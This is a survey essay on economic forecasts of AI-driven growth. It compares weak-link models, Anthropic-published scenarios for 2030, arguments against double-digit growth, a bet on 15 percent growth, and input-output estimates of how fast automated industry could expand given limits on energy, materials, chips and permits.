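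### Two simulations of the future

To model future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines a great deal and people only a little. As machines improve, they take over more tasks in production and research, so the next round of ideas comes faster. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Two forces slow it down. New ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, and the tasks people still perform hold back the rest of the economy. In this model, unlike in the formula for infinite output, workers move into the remaining tasks.

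They simulate the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first simulation, machines' productivity keeps growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, as it has in private business since 1950. In the second, AI makes all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Over ten years, machines' productivity relative to people's grows to about 1.4 times its starting level in the first simulation and 2.5 times in the second.

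If past patterns continue, growth would rise from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13 percent higher than without the acceleration.

In a simulation where all machines improve as quickly as computers did, growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Because the starting rate is already about twice the long-run American rate, it is safer to read 2030 and 2040 as ten and twenty years after machines in general start to improve that quickly.

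These growth rates are for income per person. The model also assumes that the population grows by 1 percent a year, so total GDP growth is about a percentage point higher. If past patterns continued, it would be about 3.5 percent in 2075. In the computer simulation, it would start above 4 percent and stay there for decades.

Both simulations use σ = 0.3, so weak links alone don't rule out growth of several percent a year. The simulations differ in how fast machines improve across all the automated tasks. The faster one requires both software and physical equipment, such as machines for pouring concrete or lifting patients, to improve at the pace of the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti regard the simulations as extremes and expect the real outcome to be a mix of them.

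Later revisions have widened the gap between the faster and slower simulations. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show growth reaching 13 percent in the faster one, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", named after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the date when growth reaches that rate and reports that the newer version uses σ = 0.2. In the slower simulation, where past patterns continue, the estimated gain in income by 2060 fell from 19 percent in January to 13 percent in March.

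Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, and limits such as energy would matter more. This disagreement is more about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks than about the value of σ. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) similarly describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

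### Three long-run cases

Data on past automation can't show whether machines will eventually do every task, so Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three different assumptions about the last few tasks.

Machines eventually become the cheaper way to do every task. Output then depends only on machines, and the economy can use it to build more of them. Because the machines also keep improving, growth speeds up without limit. In the computer simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date marks when the equations stop describing a possible economy. In the slower simulation, as presented in February, reaching that point took about two centuries, according to Balsinde.

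In one scenario, people must always do some essential tasks, 3 percent of all tasks in the simulations. Growth speeds up for a while as machines take over the rest. Eventually machine output is so plentiful that only the human tasks limit the economy, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. The gain along the way is still large. If machines did 95 percent of tasks infinitely well, the formula above gives an economy 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3 (20^(0.3/0.7)), even if output from the other 5 percent stayed fixed. Nearly all income would go to workers, because their work would be the only scarce input.

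In the intermediate case, machines keep taking over tasks, and the share done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at a little over a third. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how strong the feedback loop is.

Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ. Suppose total output rises by 1 percent, and some of the increase pays for research that leads to better machines. Φ is the percentage by which income per person rises as a result. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one, and growth explodes. If it is below 1, the rounds get smaller, and growth settles at a steady rate that depends on the growth of the population, n:

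long-run growth of income per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

In the computer simulation, Φ is 2.06, so growth explodes, but the last weak links still take about 40 years to stop mattering. With past patterns, Φ is 0.95, which gives a long-run growth rate of 19 percent a year (0.95 × 1 percent / 0.05). The economy approaches that rate extremely slowly, so growth in the model is only 2.5 percent in 2075.

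If past patterns continue, the three cases are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so whether some tasks will always need a person matters little for growth this century unless machines start to improve much faster than they have so far. In the computer simulation, it determines whether growth explodes or slows down within about 40 years.

The long-run rate of 19 percent is fragile, because a Φ close to 1 makes the formula very sensitive. If Φ were 0.90 instead of 0.95, growth would settle at 9 percent. Φ also depends on the automation rate that came from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

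Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / current growth of total GDP

With the inputs for private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If the automation rate is halved and nothing else changes, Φ falls to 0.57 and long-run growth slows to 1.3 percent a year instead of speeding up. If people instead improved by 1.1 percent a year, the most the accounting allows with the automation rate halved, Φ would be 0.77 and growth would settle at about 3.4 percent.

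## The view that automating computer work is enough for 4 percent or more

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in the New York Times that AI could push economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas quote this figure and note that double-digit forecasts are common among people who work in AI.

GDP growth of 4 percent or more might be possible without robots, because most Americans don't work with their hands all day. Korinek and colleagues count 62 percent of employees in management, professional, sales or office jobs. If labour earns 60 percent of income and all employees earn the same, the pay for these jobs comes to about 37 percent of GDP. If AI did much of this work and the people who used to do it took other jobs, the economy would produce more from both kinds of work.

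### How the model works

Korinek and colleagues used this idea to model the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that sells the AI system Claude, published the paper, though the five authors say the views are their own. One of them is Charles Jones, whose work with Tonetti supports the more cautious view. Several economists who doubt that growth will explode, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft.

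Some of the data, such as the share of work in which people already use Claude, also come from Anthropic. The company's most flattering estimate, based on conversations with Claude, implies that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it. Korinek and colleagues instead start from gains of 35 to 57 percent, in line with field trials and the experience of leading firms.

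The model has many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.5). AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, not those of construction workers, cleaners, drivers and care assistants. It spreads one piece of work at a time, so a law firm may review one contract with AI and the next without it. AI either helps a worker do the work faster or does it alone, in which case the work passes from labour to capital (chips, servers and the buildings that house them).

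Capital is in limited supply, so the price of renting it rises when firms want more. For every 1 percent rise in that price, the capital stock grows by 3 percent. Displaced workers have to look for new jobs, and they find it hard to change fields. From 2010 to 2019, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations. Such moves would be even harder in the two faster scenarios, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that employers hadn't yet created.

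Cognitive wages also fall slowly. Firms respond by laying people off, and unemployment rises until the other occupations have taken them in.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The paper gives three scenarios without assigning probabilities to them. The scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it helps.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
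|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
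| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and unemployment would be 3.8 percent. In the substantial scenario, growth would reach 5.4 percent, passing 4 percent at least for a year. That is faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, when the economy grew by 4.7 percent.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of workers' tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. To reach the 2030 figures, that share has to grow about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one within three and a half years. The modest scenario's 4 percent share is close to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, although he allowed ten years.

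Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's growth figures can't tell us which one we are in.

The extreme scenario also requires AI to affect more than computer work. The cognitive group is based on official job categories, so it includes nurses, surgeons, teachers and shop assistants. Korinek and colleagues concede that any division into two groups is a simplification. The scenario requires AI to be able to affect 50 of the group's 62 points, or about 80 percent of its work, which is hard to picture without machines that can turn a patient or restock a shelf. In the substantial scenario, AI affects about half of the group's work, which is easier to believe.

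They also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to do, and ran the answers through the model. The median outcome was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. The public has no special knowledge of how fast firms will adopt AI.

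### Why the gain is larger than the weak-link formula gives

Jones and Tonetti calculate that *infinite* cognitive labour would raise GDP by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. Korinek and colleagues get a 32 percent rise from AI that does less than half of cognitive work and roughly doubles productivity on it. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, while the model by Korinek and colleagues lets it change.

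The table applies that formula to the tasks from the scenarios, which make up 7.2 percent of all costs in the substantial scenario and 18 percent in the extreme one.

| Rise in GDP | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, with the scenario's productivity gain | 2.7% | 11% |
| Formula, with AI doing those tasks infinitely well | 8% | 22% |
| The model, with the scenario's productivity gain | 8.3% | 32.4% |

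Part of the difference is that displaced workers stay idle in the formula but can take other jobs in the model. A rough calculation with the paper's equations suggests that GDP in the extreme scenario would be only about 9 percent higher, not 32, if everyone whose work AI took over stayed idle.

AI also creates jobs outside the office. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a general reader's guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If designs and permits take less time, more projects go ahead and need more workers. In the extreme scenario, pay by 2030 is 34 percent higher in non-cognitive occupations than it would be without AI, and 11.5 percent lower in cognitive ones.

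The rest of the difference comes from new capital. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by only about 3 percent. The capital stock grows by 14 percent, which adds roughly another 5.5 percent to GDP, and higher unemployment lowers GDP by about half a percent.

The value of σ hardly matters here. If I use Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the rise in GDP shrinks by less than two percentage points in either scenario. Weak links hold an economy back most when some tasks become almost free and workers don't move to the others. In these scenarios, the automated tasks become at most 2.2 times as productive, and workers do move to other tasks.

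The supply of capital matters much more. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, the extreme scenario's gain would fall from 32 to 21 percent. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the gain would instead rise to 43 percent.

Korinek and colleagues admit that their setting is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because investors worldwide can pay for computing equipment, and builders can install it in a year or two.

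Even so, the investment needed is very large. In the model, the capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the 56 percent increase in the extreme scenario is worth about two years of GDP. The country would have to add that capital in three and a half years, and so invest more than half of its normal GDP every year on top of its usual investment. The substantial scenario needs about 14 percent of GDP a year. An economy that automates only computer work would still depend on people's physical work to make the chips, pour the foundations and connect the power.

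With the lower setting for the supply of capital, the GDP gain in the substantial scenario falls from 8.3 to 6.4 percent. If growth in the final year fell in proportion, it would still be about 4.6 percent.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues' model doesn't allow for rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It can therefore show growth passing 4 percent, but not whether growth would stay that high for ten years.

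Faster research could sustain growth, but it adds very little in this model. Research spending is a roughly fixed share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, the research budget is also 5 percent larger, which raises TFP growth from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Research also still depends on physical tasks, such as running experiments. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than without AI.

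The paper calls the research effects it models a likely lower bound, because discoveries in the model don't lead to better AI or more automation. More than one reviewer told Anthropic that it may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

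Without faster research, the growth in these scenarios is a one-time rise in the level of GDP, and it ends when AI has taken over all the cognitive work. An economy that grows by 4 percent a year for ten years ends up about 21 percent larger than one that grows by 2 percent. The extreme scenario exceeds that gain by 2030, although nearly all of the growth comes in a few years. To reach it, the substantial scenario would have to add another 12 percent or so in the six and a half years after 2030.

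In theory, automating all cognitive work could raise GDP enough for several decades of 4 percent growth. The paper doesn't report this case, but a rough calculation with its equations gives a GDP about 2.4 times as large as without AI, using the extreme scenario's productivity gain and assuming that everyone finds a new job. This would also take more than three times as much capital, and every office worker in the country would have to move into a job that AI can't do.

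The model assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group earns the same as everyone else there from the first day, even without the necessary skills. For example, it counts a former accountant as a fully skilled electrician. In reality, the extra output would arrive later and be smaller.

### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI", and their baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth for the next 10 to 15 years is close to the substantial scenario. They disagree with Amodei about double-digit growth, which they consider extremely unlikely in that period. They say the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Imas also works for an AI developer, as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, but he and Moll wrote in a personal capacity.

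They agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a textbook growth model, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many workers to use the machines. Full automation removes that limit, and with fairly ordinary-looking parameter values the model produces explosive growth.

Moll and Imas argue that five assumptions must all hold for this to happen in practice. If each had an independent 60 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 8 percent. The assumptions are probably not independent, though, because very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once.

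This view requires automation to be fast and to reach the whole economy. That assumption differs between the Anthropic model's scenarios, and current use is far from the extreme one. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and those firms used it for only a few of their tasks.

People also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. If a quarter of spending goes to things whose output grows by 2 percent a year, output of everything else has to grow by 12.7 percent for the economy to grow by 10 percent. If the slow-growing things take up half of spending, the rest has to grow by 18 percent. The Baumol effect tends to raise their share of spending over time.

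Moll and Imas name three kinds of product that could cause this: the output of messy jobs, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and relational goods.

A messy job is one whose tasks are hard to separate. AI could order tiles and update the schedule for the manager of a house renovation, but the manager also notices a damp patch behind a cupboard, finds a plumber at short notice and calms down the owner. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports on a book by three economists who argue that the messiest jobs, not the hardest, are the most likely to survive AI.

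These jobs can still become more productive, but it is difficult to reach double-digit growth that way. Ten years of 10 percent growth would make the economy 2.6 times as large. For the renovation manager to keep up, AI would have to remove more than 60 percent of the hours the manager spends on each project. If it removed 40 percent, the manager could run 1.7 times as many projects, which is about 5 percent growth a year over the decade. That is fast by normal standards, but it fits a baseline of 4 to 5 percent better than one of 15 percent.

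Early job figures suggest that many office jobs are messy too. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Mounk that employment of translators, customer service agents and programmers had not dropped much, although AI was already good at much of their work. He still expects AI to be about as big as the industrial revolution. His evidence is from early 2026, so it can't rule out larger losses later.

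Scarce physical inputs limit growth even where labor doesn't. An architect with AI can draw a block of flats in an afternoon, but the flats still need steel, copper, a power connection and a plot in a city where people want to live. When people get richer, they bid up the price of existing plots. Rising land prices don't count as real growth, so spending on housing can rise a lot without adding much to real GDP.

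The same inputs limit AI too, because data centres need land, power and copper. The Anthropic model has a single kind of capital and no land or materials, so the only limit on capital is that its rental price rises as firms want more. If a shortage of transformers or power plants held up construction, extra money would mostly raise prices for a few years. The extreme scenario is especially vulnerable because it needs new capital worth two years of GDP.

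Relational goods are goods whose value comes partly from a human's involvement, as Imas explained to Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Ballet is an example, because automating it would change what the audience pays for. Patel wondered whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of the economy. That depends largely on how many services people would still want from a person if a machine offered them for far less, which nobody knows yet.

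Growth also needs people to buy the output and firms to invest in producing it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how total spending could fall. Workers spend most of what they earn, and automation could move income from them to wealthy owners of capital who already have most of what they want.

This shift in income occurs in the extreme scenario, where GDP is a third larger and capital's income is 81 percent higher, but workers' total income is about what it would have been without AI. The model leaves out any effect of this shift on demand. Capital owners could invest their extra income, and building data centres also adds to demand, but firms keep building only if they expect customers.

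Explosive growth also requires that no AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value, and Moll and Imas doubt this will hold. The risk is greater the faster firms hand their systems over to AI, because a successful attack could then stop more of the economy.

The last assumption is that AI automates research and technology improves explosively. Garicano objects that a company must still take every cancer drug it invents through years of clinical trials and approvals. Korinek and colleagues also assume that research depends on physical tasks, and they get 15 percent growth for a year without any explosion in technology. So a short burst of double-digit growth doesn't require this assumption, but the assumption matters for keeping growth that high once AI has taken over the computer work.

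### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has bet money on his view. He and Andrew Ho agreed the terms in August 2026 with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems as people.

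MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000, of which $40,000 is Moll's own. Imas isn't a party to the bet. At these 4-to-1 odds, MacAskill's side gains on average only if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. Someone betting on such growth might want better odds, because winnings are worth less when everyone is suddenly much richer.

MacAskill would win the bet by early 2030 under the extreme scenario. That scenario's 15.4 percent is a logarithmic growth rate, equal to about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, or a little over 16 percent per person. Moll would win under the substantial scenario, or if growth were 14 percent in every year until 2033. Because the bet is about explosive growth, Moll could win even if AI had made the economy grow faster than it ever has.

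## The view that robots will remove the limit and growth will explode

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, growth fades once AI has taken over office work, because people still have to do everything else. If robots did everything else too, the economy could grow as fast as machines can build more machines. Several researchers think growth could then pass 30 percent a year.

### The one input nobody can build

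A bakery with four bakers gains a lot from a second oven, less from a third and nothing from a tenth, because nobody is free to fill it. The same holds for a country, which can build more machines but not more workers. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this is why investment alone can't keep income per person rising in standard growth models.

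If machines can do all the work, a firm that builds a factory can build the staff as well, and twice as many machines produce twice as much. The simplest equation for such an economy is

Y = A × K

Here Y is output, K is the value of all capital, including robots and computers, and A is the output that each dollar of capital yields in a year. If the country invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, then

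growth = s × A − δ

Suppose $100 of capital yields $60 of output a year. If the country invests half of that output and $5 of capital wears out, the capital stock grows by $25, or 25 percent. Output also grows by 25 percent, because the new machines are as productive as the old ones. At that rate, the economy doubles about every three years. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models, but that automating research alone might not.

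The result depends heavily on A, the yearly output per dollar of capital. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the American capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so $100 of capital produces only about $29 a year. With a fifth of output invested and the same depreciation, growth would be 0.7 percent. Fast growth therefore requires not only replacing workers but also getting much more output from each dollar of capital or saving far more. Robots could raise A because they can work through the night and because a robot economy would invest in factories instead of houses and offices, which produce less per dollar.

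### From history to the price of an AI worker

Davidson's case for taking explosive growth seriously starts with history. Growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He explains the acceleration with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI workers and researchers.

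Historical data this old is partly guesswork, and a curve that fits it well reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson gives more weight to the steady recent record for the near future. He also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, although the survey included no information about advanced AI. He concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

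Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be. In their model, investors split their money between ordinary capital and AI workers, technology stands still, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate that the chips and electricity needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, which is at the high end of the estimates, the cost is $150,000 and even saving all income would barely be enough. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a country that missed the threshold by a factor of ten would reach it about eight years later.

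But the $15,000 covers only computation. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, their formula would require a saving rate of about 83 percent. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, the required rate would be 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. For physical work, then, the robot's price and working hours matter more than the price of the chips.

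Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could explode for a while even if people kept some of the work. Suppose AI did 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and σ were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite output gives only a tenfold rise in GDP, because it leaves displaced workers idle. If all labour and capital moved into the remaining tenth of tasks, GDP would rise a hundredfold. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 it would still rise 27-fold, or about 12 percent a year if spread over 30 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their arguments, since nobody knows whether the share left to people would be 10 percent or 25, and the change could take much longer than a decade. Overall, they put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

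### Physical work in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI, where Erdil worked at the time, later built a fuller simulation, *GATE* (2025). In it, a planner decides each year how much of the world's output to spend on chips, AI research and other capital. More computing lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more computing. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

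GATE has no separate category for physical work; its tasks differ only in how much computing AI needs to do them. AI may be able to lift a patient later than it can draft a letter, but in the model it needs only enough computing, and nobody has to design, build or deliver a robot first. This matters less for the first result than for the second. The first 30 percent of tasks could all be computer work, since about 62 percent of American employees have cognitive occupations, but automating 70 percent would have to include a good deal of physical work.

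The simulated planner also spends far more than real investors do. The model's best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't say why real investment is so much lower. They suggest that AI developers may capture only part of the benefits, that investors may expect regulation, and that the cost of automating physical tasks is uncertain. If the last explanation is right, investors are already considering the cost of robots, which the model leaves out.

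### How fast factories could copy themselves

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) replaces the assumed value of A with data on 398 American industries. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Wassily Leontief. Official tables show how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output. Other statistics show the buildings and equipment it uses and how quickly they wear out.

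If a single industry uses up $50 of materials and parts to make $100 of machinery, wears out $5 of equipment and needs a plant worth $75, it has $45 left because it pays no wages. That is enough to make the plant 60 percent larger within a year. With 398 industries, the calculation finds the mix in which all of them grow at the same rate and each supplies exactly what the others need. No other mix can grow faster in the long run.

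If labour is free and plants run the same hours as now, this economy doubles in 1.1 years. Construction rises from about 5 percent of output today to 20 percent, machinery rises from 1 to 17 percent, and the economy makes almost nothing for consumers. Results for other rich countries are similar, with an average doubling time of about 1.3 years.

The post then adds costs and other limits on growth one by one. It assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers by working nearly all day and night. A server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the thinking of 130 workers. Later steps raise the cost of mining and fuel, allow for the delay between making a machine or building and using it, and let people consume part of the output. The table shows how many years the economy takes to double.

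| Costs included so far | Plants run as now | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Waiting time: six months for buildings, one month for equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of about half the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row corresponds to growth of about 26 percent a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth, if plants run as they do now, and about 38 percent if they run around the clock.

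These are maximum rates for present production methods. The calculation assumes that machines can do every job, that the economy already has the ideal mix of industries and that it doesn't trade. It also leaves out limits on land and the need for permits. If a steelworks still needed one human specialist for every furnace, the number of specialists would limit the growth of steel production and of everything made from steel.

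The post calls its result a conservative lower bound for anyone who expects AI to improve technology as well, but this is true only once automation is complete. According to the post, today's humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and may lack the necessary dexterity and intelligence. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time lengthens to 2.1 years before counting the other costs, but estimates of the computing needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

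The economy also has to get from its present mix to the ideal one. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* describes a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and receives a fixed share of the old economy's GDP each year. If that share is 1 percent and the sector can double in 1.2 years, as in the fourth row of the table, then by a rough calculation its net output would match the old economy's after about eight years. After four years, it would have added only about 10 percent to total output. Raising the share to 5 percent would cut the eight years to about five.

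### Work that must expand for the economy to grow

People could keep doing some jobs without slowing growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and the value of an extra unit stays limited. He suggests crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists as examples.

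Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work and that computing power will grow without limit. In that case, the economy automates all bottleneck work. If only people did one of these jobs, their fixed supply of labor would become more and more valuable until it was worth using computers instead. Once all bottleneck work is automated, output grows at the same rate as computing power, even if people keep some of the supplementary work.

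Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines wherever a job needs them, and where necessary he treats computing power as a bundle of computing and energy. His model doesn't include the trucks, cranes and robot arms themselves. If computing power grew by 40 percent a year but the number of robots by only 10 percent, physical bottleneck work would grow at closer to 10 percent.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that the physical ones are far harder to automate, in some cases impossible. In his numerical example, machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. These dates are unreliable because he takes an estimate that the world's AI chips can do 10²² calculations per second and uses it as the number per year. With this error corrected, the physical work in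 his example becomes automatable in about six years. But the example has only about 500,000 workers, and with the 165 million in the American labour force it would take about 35 years.

Under Restrepo's general formula, if cognitive and physical work each account for half of output and σ is 1, output grows at half the growth rate of computing plus half the growth rate of physical work. With computing growing by 22 percent a year, as in his example, the economy grows by about 10 percent a year even if robots never replace any workers. So a human-only bottleneck, in Restrepo's sense, rules out fast growth only if σ is below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

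### Electricity and raw materials

On the assumptions of the industrial calculation, replacing the whole American labour force with AI workers, including robots for the 38 percent outside cognitive occupations, would take roughly 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. A server that replaces 130 workers draws about 12 kilowatts, and a robot that replaces four draws about one. What the robots build would need much more power. If the economy uses as much electricity per dollar of output as before, the power supply must double every 1.2 years, as fast as the economy itself.

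No large country has come close to that. An engineer's forum post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, gives two benchmarks. China's electricity production grew by an average of 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, at the height of its building boom. Solar panels take about a year to produce the energy that went into making them, so an economy powered only by solar panels couldn't grow by more than about 100 percent a year. China's rate is far below the 80 percent a year needed to double every 1.2 years, but more than three times what 4 percent growth would need. Electricity supply is therefore a much stronger objection to explosive growth than to growth of several percent.

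The industrial calculation estimates that a fourfold expansion would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, which would take less than two and a half years at one doubling every 1.2 years. Running everything on electricity instead would lower the growth rate from about 120 percent a year to 65 percent with nuclear power, or to 57 percent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Both of these lower rates assume projected 2030 costs and leave out waiting times and consumption. They also leave out transmission lines and backup plants, so they reflect little of the grid's effect on growth. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* objects that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply.

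Metals are a smaller problem, and copper is probably the most important constraint among them. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, so miners have to dig up more rock for each tonne of copper. In an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne would take about 3.3 times as much equipment. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead in most electrical equipment, but this would make motors and transformers about 1.3 times as large. The post's estimate for the total effect of scarcer metals is about 0.02 on a growth rate of 0.79. Its author wrote the appendices behind these estimates with heavy help from AI and considers them less polished.

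### Computer chips and memory

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers. The industrial calculation is more optimistic, partly because a human works about 2,000 hours a year and a server can run more than four times as long. At its prices, 1.3 million servers costing about $540 billion would replace the thinking of every American worker. Both estimates assume that AI software uses chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons. If AI needed ten times as much computing, the servers would cost $5.4 trillion.

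The estimates count only the calculations an AI system performs, but the system also has to keep its model in fast memory. A shortage of memory chips could therefore limit the number of AI workers even if processors were plentiful. The industrial calculation includes memory only as part of the price of a server, which it holds constant. If every firm ordered servers at once, prices would rise until chip makers had built new plants. This could slow growth considerably in the first few years, but it would matter less later because machines could build memory plants too.

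Progress in chips has also slowed. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) show that microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. This weakens the case that computing power will keep growing at past rates without much more spending. It doesn't affect the industrial calculation, which assumes that chips never improve and that the economy just makes more of them.

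### Permits and grid connections

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and a developer may first have to wait for a permit and a power connection. The industrial calculation treats capital as idle during such delays. If people consume none of the output, a two-year wait cuts the growth rate from 120 to about 60 percent a year. A rough extension of the calculation to a five-year wait gives about 35 percent, or around 16 percent if people consume half the output.

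A delay, however, harms growth less than a cap on how much can be added each year. If an electricity company can connect only a fixed number of new sites each year, capacity grows by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth falls. Growth that starts at 10 percent falls to 5 percent once capacity has doubled. For growth to stay high, approval offices, line crews and transformer factories have to expand as fast as everything else, and robots cannot grant planning permission unless the law allows it.

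Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be enormous and countries would have to hold back together for decades. They note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got around the bans until Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. The example applies better to rules against AI software, which is easy to copy, than to planning law, since a company can't secretly build a power station in a town that has refused one. But one large country that approved projects quickly could grow much faster than its neighbours, which would put pressure on them to follow.

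### Who would buy the output

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) responds in detail to the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. It argues, among other things, that people are the final buyers of everything. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the country would be left with the equivalent of China's empty cities. The paper adds that even the very rich have limited time to enjoy what they buy.

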